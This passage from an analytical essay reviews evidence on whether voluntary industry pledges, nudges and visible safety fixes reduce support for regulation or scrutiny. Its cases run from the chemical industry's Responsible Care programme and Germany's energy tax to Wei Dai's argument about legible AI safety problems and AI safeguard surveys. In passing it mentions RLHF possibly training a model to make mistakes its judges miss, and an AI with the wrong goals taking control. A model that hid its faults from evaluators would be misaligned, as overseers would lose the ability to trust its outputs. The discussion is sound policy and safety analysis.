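Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the theory on 17 toxic chemicals in the United States. Companies' emissions of these chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation required it. States with more members of two large conservation groups per person had lower emissions for each dollar of industrial output, even after the researchers allowed for the possibility that pollution affects membership. A federal law had also made companies report their emissions publicly. This made it easier to find out who was polluting and, Maxwell and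 colleagues argued, increased the threat of regulation.

This evidence suggests that a threat of regulation leads to voluntary cuts, though other changes, such as cleaner technology, may explain some of the fall. It does not show that the cuts then prevented laws. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments that test this step directly by measuring how people respond to a voluntary programme.

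*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) uses a model that includes boycotts and the passage of time, and finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. When there is no active regulator, companies restrain themselves to prevent or end a boycott, which helps activists and harms companies. Companies benefit and activists lose when there is an active regulator, because companies then restrain themselves to keep it from acting. The same promise by an AI company could therefore be a real concession in a country with no AI regulator and a way to postpone a rule in a country that has one.

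### Wei Dai's argument about deployment

The theories so far are mostly about people outside the companies who stop pressing for safety. *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai's November 2025 essay, is about the leaders who decide whether to release an AI system. Dai argued that they hold a system back while legible problems, meaning those they can easily understand, look unsolved, but may release it with illegible ones still open. Solving legible problems therefore brings deployment forward, leaves less time to solve the illegible ones, and may do net harm.

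If leaders would wait for a legible problem to be solved before deploying AI, solving it sooner would not make the deployed system any safer from that problem. Suppose that researchers will need six years to solve it, and that leaders will deploy as soon as they do. If extra researchers reduce the six years to four, the system arrives two years earlier, and people working on illegible problems lose those two years. Dai compared this with research that makes AI more capable, which also brings deployment forward.

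Dai's examples of legible problems are an AI system that says it wants to cause human extinction and one that helps terrorists build biological weapons. The essay gives no example of an illegible problem, because readers would probably fail to understand it or dismiss it, and several commenters found this omission frustrating. Dai later published a separate list. One commenter suggested that problems may be legible because they are important, in which case following Dai's argument would move scarce researchers from urgent work to fruitless speculation.

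Dai's main recommendation was to make illegible problems legible. If leaders hold back until every problem they understand is solved, explaining a hidden problem to them is almost as useful as solving it. But once a problem is legible, further work on it can become harmful if other problems are still hidden. Dai thought that people and organisations should be ready to change direction when this happens.

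### Do leaders wait?

Many replies disputed the idea that leaders wait, which one commenter called "the halt assumption". Another expected competition to lead companies to deploy a system even if somebody had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. A third gave an example of plainly useful work, which was improving a company's model specification, the document that sets out how its AI should behave. The specification affects how safe the AI is, but a poor one would probably not delay a release. If nobody improves it, the company has a worse specification and the dangerous AI arrives just as soon.

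In the earlier example, if competition forces leaders to deploy in three years whatever happens, cutting the time needed to solve a legible problem from six years to four does not bring deployment forward. The work is still a gain, because it leaves researchers closer to a solution when the system comes out.

Dai replied that the argument could be restated for "safety problems that are actually likely to gate deployment", meaning problems that would delay a release. This answers the objection but makes the conclusion much narrower. Most safety work might then be harmless, and only work on these few problems would be suspect. People would also need evidence that a problem would delay a release, and showing that it is easy to understand is not enough.

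The objection also weakens Dai's recommendation. Explaining a hidden problem to leaders delays deployment only if they wait once they understand it. If they deploy anyway, the explanation may still attract researchers and funding, but it is no longer almost as good as a solution.

### Other replies to Dai

Paul Christiano objected that work on a visible problem may prepare researchers for a hidden one. Dai replied with doubts about how promising the existing ways of controlling far more capable AI are, and asked whether some even less legible problems would be better to work on. A commenter argued that safety research may be most productive just before AI becomes dangerous, because researchers can then demonstrate a problem in real systems and test solutions. The same evidence would make the problem legible, so researchers who avoided legible problems would abandon them just as they became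 easier to solve.

Work on a visible problem doesn't always solve it. One commenter mentioned research on "jailbreaks", prompts that get an AI model to break its own rules. If attacks keep succeeding despite new defences, the published results support more caution. Research can therefore delay deployment or hasten it, depending on the results.

The researcher John Wentworth distrusted arguments of this form, in which someone opposes a plainly good act because other people will respond badly to it. The usual answer to such arguments is that "good things are good". By similar reasoning, nobody should install smoke alarms in a block of flats, because the owner might then let people move in before anyone has found the faulty wiring. Dai replied that many people already accept such reasoning about research that makes AI more capable. Wentworth thought that case was different because the research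 directly builds something dangerous. Dai answered that even a more capable AI does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it.

Wentworth did not fully endorse the "good things are good" reply, and it doesn't refute Dai. The alarms could do net harm if the owner would otherwise have kept the flats empty until an electrician checked the wiring. But that situation is unusual, and anyone who wants to stop a plainly useful safety measure should have to show that it applies. Without such evidence, the argument could be used against almost any improvement.

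Wentworth was more worried that fixes for visible problems make hidden ones worse. His central example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This can remove a great deal of obviously bad behaviour. But it rewards whatever looks good to the judges, so a model could also learn to make mistakes they don't notice.

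If a fix hides faults, it does harm even when leaders release the system on the same date as they would have without it, so the objection that leaders don't wait does not apply. A fix that only brings deployment forward would be safe if leaders promised to wait anyway, but one that hides faults has to be replaced or changed. Researchers also need tests that do not rely on the judgements used in training.

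### The public and the people in charge

In both Dai's argument and Edelman's, a visible measure leaves a less visible danger behind, but the two differ on who understands that danger. In Edelman's theory, the organised few know what a law really does, and most of the public does not. In Dai's argument, the few people in charge fail to see the remaining problem. This can happen even if the public is not reassured, or does not know that anyone has solved a problem.

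Evidence for one theory is therefore not evidence for the other. If polls showed that people were just as worried after an AI company's announcement, that would count against Edelman's theory but wouldn't be evidence for or against Dai's. To test Dai's argument, researchers would need to know why companies delayed particular releases, and whether they went ahead once a particular problem was solved. Leaders could sincerely believe a system was safe and deploy it even while public pressure remained as strong as ever.

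The theories also imply different remedies. If Edelman is right, campaigners should tell the public what a measure leaves out. If Dai is right, researchers should brief the people who approve releases and persuade them that there may be serious problems they cannot yet see. Neither kind of information would help much against the companies in Maxwell and colleagues' model, because residents there already know how much pollution remains. Making it easier to campaign would usually help in that case, up to a point.

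One of Dai's comments, about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns the public about advanced AI, covers both audiences. Dai thought MIRI relied too heavily on a single danger, that an AI with the wrong goals could take control. If somebody announced a breakthrough on that problem, Dai expected the public and policymakers to see no remaining reason to hold back, even though other serious problems remained unsolved. A campaign built around one vivid risk may make it easier for a single fix to end the demand for caution.

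## Experiments on industry self-regulation and demand for law

Maxwell and colleagues' model implies that companies can prevent a strict law by making a modest improvement first. But their pollution data could not show whether such an improvement reduces support for the law among people who would otherwise demand it. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz of Stanford tested this on more than 7,300 people in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*. They looked for crowding out, a fall in support for a stronger measure caused by a weaker one.

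The researchers surveyed 2,374 affiliates of the American bird conservation society Audubon, 1,722 people who had signed petitions, 1,708 members of the public, and two samples of government officials (923 and 608 people). Respondents rated their support for strict rules on a 100-point scale, read that companies had acted voluntarily, and then rated their support again. The experiments covered six environmental issues.

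### Breadth and depth

The breadth of a voluntary programme is the share of companies that take part, and its depth is how much each of them does. Plastic packaging, one of the issues, can illustrate the difference (the figures here are invented). Suppose a proposed law would make every company cut its packaging by 50%. If all companies voluntarily cut theirs by 10%, the programme is broad but shallow. If half of them cut theirs by 20%, it is narrower but deeper. If the companies are the same size, total plastic falls by 10% either way, so someone who cared only about plastic would see the same remaining need for the law.

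Breadth turned out to matter a great deal. When every company joined, support for strict rules fell in every group, even if the companies did little:

| Group | Support before | Fall | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates | 69 | 14 | 55 |
| Petition signers | 76 | 11 | 65 |
| General public | 50 | about 10 | about 40 |
| Government officials | 39 | 9 | 30 |

When only half the companies joined, support fell by between almost nothing and three points. On wind turbines, narrow action increased support for strict rules.

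One likely reason is that when half an industry has stayed out, a law would still have an obvious use. It would make the remaining companies do their share, and the volunteers have already shown that the change is feasible. If the result carries over to AI, one developer's promise should do little to weaken support for a law, while a joint pledge by all the leading developers could weaken it considerably.

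### Who changed their minds, and by how much

The experimental results are closer to Maxwell and colleagues' account than to Edelman's. Edelman expected symbols to calm a large, poorly informed public while organised groups kept pressing for what they wanted. In the experiments, however, support fell by more points among Audubon affiliates than among the general public, and it fell by the largest proportion, nearly a quarter, among officials. Respondents also learned how many companies had joined and how much they had done, so support could fall without anyone being misled.

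The activists, who had signed petitions, did not treat the problems as settled either. After reading that every company had acted, they still rated strict rules at 65 on average, well above the public's starting average. The experiments are therefore good evidence that self-regulation reduces demand for law, but weak evidence that it ends scrutiny too early.

A fall of about a fifth may or may not leave people less safe. In the invented calculation at the start, the risk was 100, and without a fix there was a 60% chance of a law that would halve it, which left an expected risk of 70. If the fall in support reduced the law's chances by a fifth as well, they would drop to 48%. For a fix that removes *f* from the original risk, the expected risk would be:

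(100 − *f*) × (1 − 0.48 × 0.5) = 0.76 × (100 − *f*)

This is below 70 as long as *f* is more than about 8. A voluntary measure that removed a tenth of the risk would leave people slightly safer despite the crowding out, but one that removed a twentieth would leave them slightly less safe. Shallow promises by a whole industry are the dangerous case because they can eliminate much of the support for a law while removing very little risk.

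The weak point in this calculation is the step from support to legislation. A law's chances of passing need not fall in proportion to its average support rating. Losing some support may make no difference to a bill with votes to spare, but a small loss could defeat one expected to pass by a single vote.

### When company action increases support

In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) ran two studies of politically contested business practices, a category that includes sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, and got a different result. They tested whether people would see less need for a law because companies seemed to be managing the problem, or would take the companies' action as a sign that the problem needed regulating. They found that announcements of changes in corporate practice can increase support for a law, although the effect depended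 on people's political orientation. They suggested that legislators use corporate endorsements when informing the public about a bill.

Both results could be right, because they concern different laws. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules stricter than what the companies had done, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring the same practices that companies had adopted. When a large food company switches to cage-free eggs, a law requiring them looks more affordable, and the company may welcome a law that binds its competitors. But the switch doesn't make people more likely to support going further, such as by banning egg farming. A voluntary measure could therefore make a law requiring the same practice more likely and a stricter law less likely. If an AI company started testing its models for dangerous abilities, it might increase support for compulsory testing but reduce support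 for requiring a regulator to license each model.

The order of the questions may also have contributed. In the Stanford experiments, people rated strict rules on an issue before they read about the companies, so they were already thinking about the issue. The announcement therefore had little chance to produce the effect described in Dana and Nadler's second hypothesis, which is to make people notice a problem they had overlooked. Outside a survey, many people may first hear of a risk through a well-known company's announcement.

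A third possible explanation is that companies often adopt contested practices one at a time, so the public may assume that many others have not followed. That would resemble the condition in which half the companies joined, where Malhotra and colleagues also found little crowding out and one case of backfire.

Average effects are harder to interpret when political camps respond differently. If a company's announcement raised support for a law by ten points in one camp and lowered it by ten in another of the same size, the average would not change, but the politics of the law might change a lot. Corporate action would then matter most through its effect on the people whose votes the bill depended on.

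### What a single sitting cannot show

The Stanford respondents gave their two ratings a short time apart, with the companies' action fresh in their minds, so their answers cannot show whether support would still have been lower a month later. Support might have recovered as people forgot the announcement, or fallen further if the companies kept advertising what they had done. Asking the same question twice also creates problems, because some people will guess that the researchers expect a change and others will want to appear consistent.

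The experiments also did not measure attention. Respondents had to think about packaging or wind turbines to answer the survey, even if they would not have done so otherwise. To find out whether a voluntary measure makes people stop thinking about a risk, researchers would have to return weeks later and ask an open question, such as which problems most need the government's attention, before mentioning the risk.

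The scenarios were also simpler than real political disputes. Respondents read that the companies had acted and could take that as given. In a real one, campaigners would say the promise was too weak, reporters might discover that a company had broken it, and people who distrust the industry might never have believed it. Crowding out could be much smaller in these conditions. But officials looking for a reason to drop an unpopular bill could make more use of a voluntary programme than any survey would suggest.

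Finally, the experiments measured demand for law, not scrutiny. To see what happens to scrutiny, researchers have to look at what regulators did.

### Fewer inspections for volunteers

The American 33/50 programme allows such a check. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started it in 1991 and asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. It eventually invited 10,167 companies. Only 1,294 joined, but they accounted for almost 59% of the releases in 1990. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* pointed out that nobody could enforce the commitments. The EPA also stated that companies that joined would "receive no relief from normal enforcement attention".

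Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, found that members of a voluntary pollution-reduction program faced fewer inspections and less enforcement. They followed 319 manufacturers with 1,257 facilities from 1989 to 1995, and used statistical models to adjust for size, industry, past emissions and past violations. By 1995, membership had reduced clean-air inspections at a facility by an estimated 37% and made enforcement action, which ranges from a notice of violation to a criminal charge, 44% less likely. But inspections hardly changed in 1992, and the estimates for 1994 were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

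Lower pollution does not explain these figures. Innes and Sam estimated separately that participants' lower emissions reduced inspections by about 6%, on top of the 37% reduction associated with membership itself.

Companies seem to have expected less scrutiny from regulators if they joined the programme. Those that had faced enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 were about 12 percentage points more likely to join, other things being equal. The programme therefore attracted companies that regulators had most reason to watch, and scrutiny of them fell after they joined.

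The public had little to do with this. Innes and Sam noted that even a researcher needed some effort to find out which companies had joined, and they saw little sign that participants had gained wider recognition. Because the promise was visible to officials rather than voters, a survey of public opinion could have found no reassurance even as inspections fell by a third.

Researchers dispute how much the 33/50 programme reduced pollution, so it is unclear whether having fewer inspections harmed anyone. Innes and Sam estimated that joining reduced participants' emissions by a total of more than 45% of their 1990 level, with at least 70% of the reduction coming in the first year. If they are right, regulators had good reason to send inspectors elsewhere. But they also reported that an earlier study had put the reduction below 19%, and that another had found no effect after allowing for changes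 over time. If there was no effect, regulators cut inspections without getting lower emissions in return. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) described a wider debate in which some researchers think voluntary pollution programmes are quite effective and others consider them useless or worse.

The EPA could still see whether a participant's reported emissions were falling, because companies had to report their toxic releases to a national database, the Toxic Release Inventory, whether or not they had joined. Relaxing inspections is much riskier when a promise is the only information a regulator has.

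### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In 1984 a chemical release at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Its main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. Nash explains in *Industry Codes of Practice* that the chemical, oil and forestry industries used such codes to defend themselves against public regulation.

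Responsible Care was broad and shallow, the combination that reduced support for strict rules in the Stanford experiments. One member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, and the code contained over 100 management practices, but it set no level for emissions. For instance, a company had to make "ongoing" reductions in waste but could decide how large they should be. It also assessed its own progress, and no outsider had to verify the result.

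*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) found that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, did not improve faster than other chemical companies. It used the Toxic Release Inventory to compare each facility's emissions, weighted by toxicity, with those expected for its size and line of business. Companies with relatively high emissions were more likely to be members. In some models, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the gap was not statistically significant in models that allowed for lasting differences between companies. The study therefore offers weak evidence that the program helped and only slightly stronger evidence that it did harm.

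The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox found that the rate of improvement rose after 1990, but that members improved no faster than they had before. They suggested that the code might have directed outsiders' attention to the companies that had not joined, putting pressure on those companies rather than on members. This explanation also fits their worry that membership could act as a "smoke screen", because a common label makes it harder to tell careful companies from careless ones.

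*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimates, from data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. A different statistical method gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

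The evidence that Responsible Care worked is strongest for accidents, the kind of event that had caused the alarm. The code seems to have done little or nothing about everyday pollution, which was a less dramatic danger. Anyone who judged it by whether there was another Bhopal would have thought well of it and missed the remaining risk. But it would be equally wrong to call the code merely symbolic because it did not reduce pollution.

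None of these studies shows that Responsible Care prevented a law. They measured emissions and accidents, and nobody can observe the laws Congress would have passed without the code. The studies do show that scrutiny continued. Researchers could check the industry's claims because companies had to report emissions for all 246 chemicals that King and Lenox analysed, regardless of what their trade association said.

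The code also became stricter. According to Nash, the association set a deadline of the end of 1999 for members to adopt every practice, and began giving a board committee the names of members that lagged behind. In 2000 it decided to rank members on parts of their performance, but it shared the ranking only with members. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that the programme made independent certification compulsory in 2005. Andrew King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox had directly helped to improve the programme. King is not a neutral judge of his own research, but it is plausible that the weak code gave researchers a public promise to test and that the poor results gave the association a reason to strengthen it. Compulsory outside checks still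 came about sixteen years after the first version of the code.

### Germany's shelved energy tax

In Germany, a voluntary promise took the place of a proposed energy tax. The federal government shelved the tax after German industry declared in 1995 that it would limit its carbon dioxide emissions. That November, the German industry federation, BDI, and its Japanese counterpart, Keidanren, argued in their *Joint Statement by Keidanren / BDI* (1995) that an energy tax would raise production costs out of all proportion to its ecological benefits. They wanted voluntary agreements instead. Böhringer and Rutherford report that campaigns for such agreements led several industrialised countries to suspend plans for carbon taxes.

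The promise was less demanding than it sounded. The European Environment Agency's *Germany* records that industry offered in 1995 to cut its "specific" emissions by up to 20% by 2005, compared with 1987. Specific emissions are measured per unit of output or a similar quantity, so total emissions could stay the same or grow. For example, if a factory emits 20% less per tonne of steel but produces 25% more steel, its total emissions do not change. In 1996 industry dropped the words "up to" and changed the comparison year to 1990.

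Kübler (1998), in *German Industry's Declaration on Climate Protection*, compared the revised promise of 1996 with the statistics. By 1994 and 1995, before signing it, industry had already achieved most of what it promised for 2005. The government had therefore given up a tax largely in exchange for reductions that had already happened. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, a voluntary cut reduces pollution by at least as much as people think it does, whereas much of the German cut was something companies had done anyway.

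The declaration may not have fooled anyone. The government was bargaining openly with industry and may have been glad of an excuse to drop a tax that employers opposed. If it would have dropped the tax anyway, the declaration did not harm the climate. It could still have made the decision easier to defend, because ministers could point to a promise instead of admitting that they had given in.

The tax soon returned to the agenda. When industry and the government updated their agreement in November 2000, Germany already had an ecological tax reform, which European Sources Online lists among the country's main climate measures. According to the International Energy Agency's *Agreement with Industry on CO2 Emissions Cuts*, the new agreement set higher targets of a 28% reduction in carbon dioxide by 2005 and a 35% reduction in a wider group of greenhouse gases by 2012, both compared with 1990.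 In return, the government agreed to postpone regulation again and to take industry's contribution into account in the eco-tax.

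## Experiments on perceived progress and on AI safeguards

When German ministers shelved the energy tax, they could cite a promise from industry. Ordinary people may also want less government action on a problem once they feel that they or others have made progress on it. Researchers have tested this mostly with climate policy, though a few experiments have come close to testing it with AI.

### Listing one's own efforts

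After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan shut down most of its reactors, and a campaign called setsuden ("power saving") urged people to use less electricity. About four years later, the political scientist Seth Werfel surveyed around 12,000 people in Japan. Half read about the campaign and ticked off the energy-saving steps they had taken, such as unplugging appliances. The others either read about it without a checklist or read nothing about it. According to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*, people who filled in the checklist were about 13% less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions. They also ranked energy and the environment lower among national priorities.

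Werfel ran further surveys, which brought the total to more than 14,000 people. In one, sent to about 200 people who had not seen the checklist the first time, opposition to government action grew most among those who now ticked the most boxes, according to Stanford University's *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues*. A list with only one very easy act, such as recycling something in the past week, made no significant difference. But people who ticked a box saying that they thought recycling was important were 15% less likely to support the tax. A small step may therefore affect support only among people who think the step is important. Werfel also tested whether feeling morally good about oneself explained the results, but the test was inconclusive.

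The checklist did not change how much electricity people had saved, so support fell because it drew their attention to progress they had already made. A company's safety announcement could have the same effect by reminding people of something the company did long before.

The comparison with AI has a weakness, because Werfel's respondents had made the effort themselves, and some may have felt they had done their share and should not have to pay as well. People who read that a company has changed a refusal policy have made no such effort, so they don't have this reason to oppose a law.

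### A mild measure next to a strong one

Experiments with nudges are a closer match, because the government acts and the public only judges the result. A nudge is a mild measure that steers people's choices without forbidding anything. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, reviewed experiments in which a nudge that signed households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out reduced support for a carbon tax.

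In the first experiment, 70% of participants supported the tax when it was the only option, but 55% did when they could choose the tax, the nudge or both. The researchers then tested whether people dislike adopting two policies at once. A nudge towards saving for retirement left support for the carbon tax at 44%, but the green nudge cut it from 45% to 26%. Support fell only when the milder measure addressed the same problem as the tax.

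Policy expertise did little to prevent this effect. Among graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held a job that influenced policy, 76% supported the tax when asked about it first, but only 59% did when asked about the nudge first. A visible fix for an AI risk usually comes before any law, the same order that lowered support for the tax.

Participants typically rated the nudge as at least as effective as the tax, although the tax would do far more to reduce emissions. The last experiment therefore tried correcting them:

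| What participants read | Support for the tax |
|---|---|
| The tax first, then the nudge | 70% |
| The nudge first, then the tax | 60% |
| The nudge first, with a note that it would cut emissions only slightly | 72% |
| The nudge first, with a note that the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes | 73% |

The note about the nudge's small effect restored support for the tax and hardly changed support for the nudge. This is the best experimental evidence for the middle step of the argument about visible fixes. People overrated a modest measure, supported a strong one less, and changed their minds when they learned how little the modest one did. Raimi reported the same for geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet by technical means. Telling people that geoengineering could not solve climate change alone reduced or removed its effect on their support for cutting emissions.

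Two things weaken the evidence. First, the gap between 70% and 60% was only marginally significant, so the corrections may have repaired less damage than the table suggests. Second, making the tax look cheaper worked just as well as making the nudge look weaker, so some participants may have known that the nudge was modest and welcomed it as a way to avoid paying. A correction helps people who are mistaken about a fix, so it would do little for anyone who wants an excuse.

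Knook and colleagues found a similar effect in *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022). They surveyed 1,846 owners of "lifestyle blocks", small rural properties in New Zealand. Some first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste to limit climate change. According to Landcare Research's *Crowding out*, these people then gave less support to national climate policy, such as higher fuel prices. Support for pest control to protect wildlife was less likely to fall.

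The effect was stronger among people who worried a lot about climate change. Werfel's recycling result was likewise largest among those who said they cared most about the environment. This pattern is bad news if it carries over to AI, because worried people are the most likely to press for scrutiny. It may simply be that people who start with strong support have more room to lower it.

### Results that point the other way

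In *Moderating spillover*, Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021) investigated when Werfel's result holds. In the first of two studies, they divided 3,373 American adults into three groups. One group filled in a checklist of 13 common energy-saving habits, another filled in the checklist and wrote a sentence or two on how these habits related to their values, and the third did neither. Everyone then read about a carbon tax of $50 a tonne. Some read that it would cost the average consumer about $60 a month, while others read a version stressing that polluting industries would pay.

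The checklist reduced support only when individuals bore the cost and people had not connected their habits to their values. When they had, support for the tax rose. Sparkman and colleagues had expected this pattern. People who already save energy may find it unfair to pay more, but they may also think industry should now do its part.

Most AI safety laws would put their direct costs on companies, so people should rarely feel that they have personally done enough. But the sense of fairness could favour companies that have acted first. That may be why industry-wide voluntary action lowered support for strict rules in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, even though industry would have borne much of the cost.

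Feeling that one has done enough does not always reduce support for further action. The Institute for Public Relations' *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior* summarises three surveys of American adults from 2021 and 2022, two with more than 2,400 people each. Reminders of past efforts strengthened people's sense that they had taken enough action. But they also strengthened people's view of themselves as environmentalists, and willingness to act collectively did not fall. Support for a carbon tax on companies rose, and support for one on individuals did not change. If researchers had measured only whether people felt they had done enough, they would have found complacency but missed that it did not reduce political support.

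Almost all these experiments reminded people of something or asked them to imagine a policy. Lacasse (2017), in *Can't Hurt, Might Help*, instead randomly assigned some of 125 participants to take up a new green habit of their choice for three weeks. They became more likely to contact their senator about climate change, but the habit had little direct effect on their support for laws to reduce emissions. The study was small, but it measured political pressure as well as opinions.

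Outside experiments, green behaviour and support for green policy generally go together. *Pro-environmental behaviour and support for environmental policy* (Sharpe, Perlaviciute and Steg, 2021) reports this pattern in three studies. Among 343 Dutch residents, the correlation between saving energy and supporting energy policies was 0.20 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). It weakened after the researchers accounted for how much people valued nature. They concluded that neither behaviour nor policy support has much influence on the other, because the same motivation produces both. A correlation like this cannot rule out a small crowding-out effect, because the shared motivation could hide it.

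People may also want more from the government because they think its first measure worked. Montfort (2023) surveyed Swiss voters shortly before a referendum on a climate law in June 2021. Those who thought earlier policies had brought benefits were more willing to support higher carbon prices. In the nudge experiments, by contrast, people with a higher opinion of the mild measure supported the tax less. Both can happen, because a success may suggest that the work is finished or that the next step is worth the money. The Swiss result is only an association, and people who like climate policy may view both past and new measures favorably.

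### How large the effect usually is

Maki, Carrico and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover*, pooled 77 results from 22 studies of how one green act affects the next. They measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people normally differ from one another:

- Intentions to do something else for the environment rose by 0.17.
- Actual behaviour fell by 0.03.
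- Support for policy fell by 0.01.

An effect of 0.01 is negligible. If half of an unaffected group scored above some level of support, about 49.6% of the affected group would. A later update with 38 studies and 26,613 participants also found strong evidence that one green act does not change other behaviour. Effects on intentions, whether positive or negative, are a poor guide to behaviour, since people who intended to do more did not actually do it.

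The effect was much larger in the nudge experiments. Their pooled estimate for environmental policy was a drop of 0.30 standard deviations, which would take the same group from 50% to about 38%. The effect was probably larger because a nudge and a tax are both policies for the same problem, so people can see one as a substitute for the other, whereas recycling a bottle and voting for a tax are different kinds of act. Visible AI fixes and AI laws also address the same problem, so the nudge results are probably the better guide, although they come from one set of experiments. Averages can also hide effects in opposite directions. *A review of consistency in climate action* described effects of this kind as small and highly varied.

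### Safeguards and support for an AI project

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest AI equivalent of these experiments, a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. Respondents imagined working at a technology company in 2034 and coming to believe that its largest AI model might have subjective experience, the ability to perceive and feel. One group read that the company had safeguards to make painful experiences less likely, another read that it had none, and a third read nothing about safeguards. Everyone rated their support for the project from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

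| | Safeguards present | Safeguards unmentioned | Safeguards absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, average rating | 0.54 | 0.52 | −0.60 |
| Public, average rating | 0.25 | 0.04 | −0.70 |
| AI researchers in favour | 56% | 54% | 22% |
| Public in favour | 48% | 42% | 21% |

Across both samples, the project's rating was about one point higher with safeguards than without. But ratings did not differ significantly between projects with safeguards and those where safeguards weren't mentioned. The public's average was slightly higher when safeguards were present, so they may have had a small effect on that group.

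One explanation is that people assume a company has safeguards unless they hear otherwise. An announcement would then add little reassurance. This would be a problem of its own, because the public would credit a company with a fix even if it had not announced one. Another explanation is that people who read nothing about safeguards did not think about suffering at all, because only the other two versions mentioned painful experiences. Participants were not asked what they had assumed, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

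It also provides little evidence about how people view AI risks to humans. The safeguards protected the model from suffering, so someone could think them excellent and still fear what the model might do.

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found a larger shift in a poll reported in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It surveyed 1,007 likely American voters through online panels on 10 and 11 June. Given a choice between banning local data centers and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose to allow them. When the second option was to allow them with guardrails, 38% chose the identically worded ban and 47% chose to allow them. The change was greater for AI itself. While 63% preferred a temporary ban on more powerful systems to no regulation, only 21% preferred a ban to mandatory safety standards.

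### Reassurance that makes sense

Neither result shows that anyone was fooled. In the first, people were told as fact that the company had safeguards. A project that takes care to prevent suffering is better than one that does not, so they had good reason to rate the two differently.

The poll is even easier to explain without false reassurance. A voter who likes regulated data centers best, a ban second and unregulated data centers least would choose the ban in the first question and the data centers in the second, without becoming any less worried about AI. If 38 voters in 100 always prefer the ban and 19 rank the options like this voter, support for the ban drops from 57% to 38% even though nobody has changed their mind. The guardrails also included job protections, such as retraining for workers, so some voters may have chosen the data centers in the second question for reasons unrelated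 to safety.

Researchers would have to vary how good the safeguards are to find false reassurance. Suppose a voter thinks a ban is justified whenever risk is above 60, and the risk is now 100. Safeguards that cut the risk to 50 should end the voter's support for a ban, but safeguards that cut it only to 90 should not. If weak safeguards reduce support for a ban as much as strong ones do, people are responding to the word "safeguards" rather than to how much protection they provide. Neither the survey experiment nor the poll compared weak safeguards with strong ones.

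They also measured support for a project or a policy, which is different from vigilance. A voter can accept a regulated data center and still insist on monthly inspections.

### What a warning implies about everything else

Research on warning labels offers more direct evidence that a safety measure can make people trust things it does not cover. When some false headlines carry a warning, readers find the headlines without warnings more believable. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes this finding, called the implied truth effect, in its review of earlier experiments. Readers seem to assume that somebody has checked the unlabeled headlines and found nothing wrong.

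Readers are partly right to trust a headline more when it has no warning. If 100 of 200 headlines are false and fact-checkers put warnings on 20 of the false ones, 100 of the remaining 180 are true. A headline without a warning then has a 56% chance of being true, up from 50%. But a reader who thinks the fact-checkers caught 80 false headlines would put the chance at 83%, because 100 of the remaining 120 would be true. The rise to 56% is justified, and the rest comes from overestimating how many false headlines the fact-checkers caught.

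According to the same review, the effect persisted when researchers explained the labelling policy to participants. This is less encouraging than the nudge experiments, in which one note about the nudge's limits was enough. People may find it easier to remember that a measure is weak than to remember what it doesn't cover.

Labels on AI-generated pictures had a similar side effect in an experiment that *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises. As intended, the labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images. But they also made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labelled images. Participants treated the label as a verdict on the claim, though it only showed where the picture came from. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) cites a comparable misunderstanding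 of labels on news headlines, which reduced trust even in true headlines because readers assumed that AI had written the whole text.

Labels can also inform people that content is AI-generated while doing little to reduce its influence. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested messages about four policy proposals, which were labelled as written by AI, labelled as written by a human, or left unlabelled. Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6% believed it. Yet the labels had no significant effect on how far the messages changed people's views, how accurate people judged them to be, or whether people intended to share them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels did lower perceived accuracy in a representative sample of British adults, but had only limited effects beyond that.

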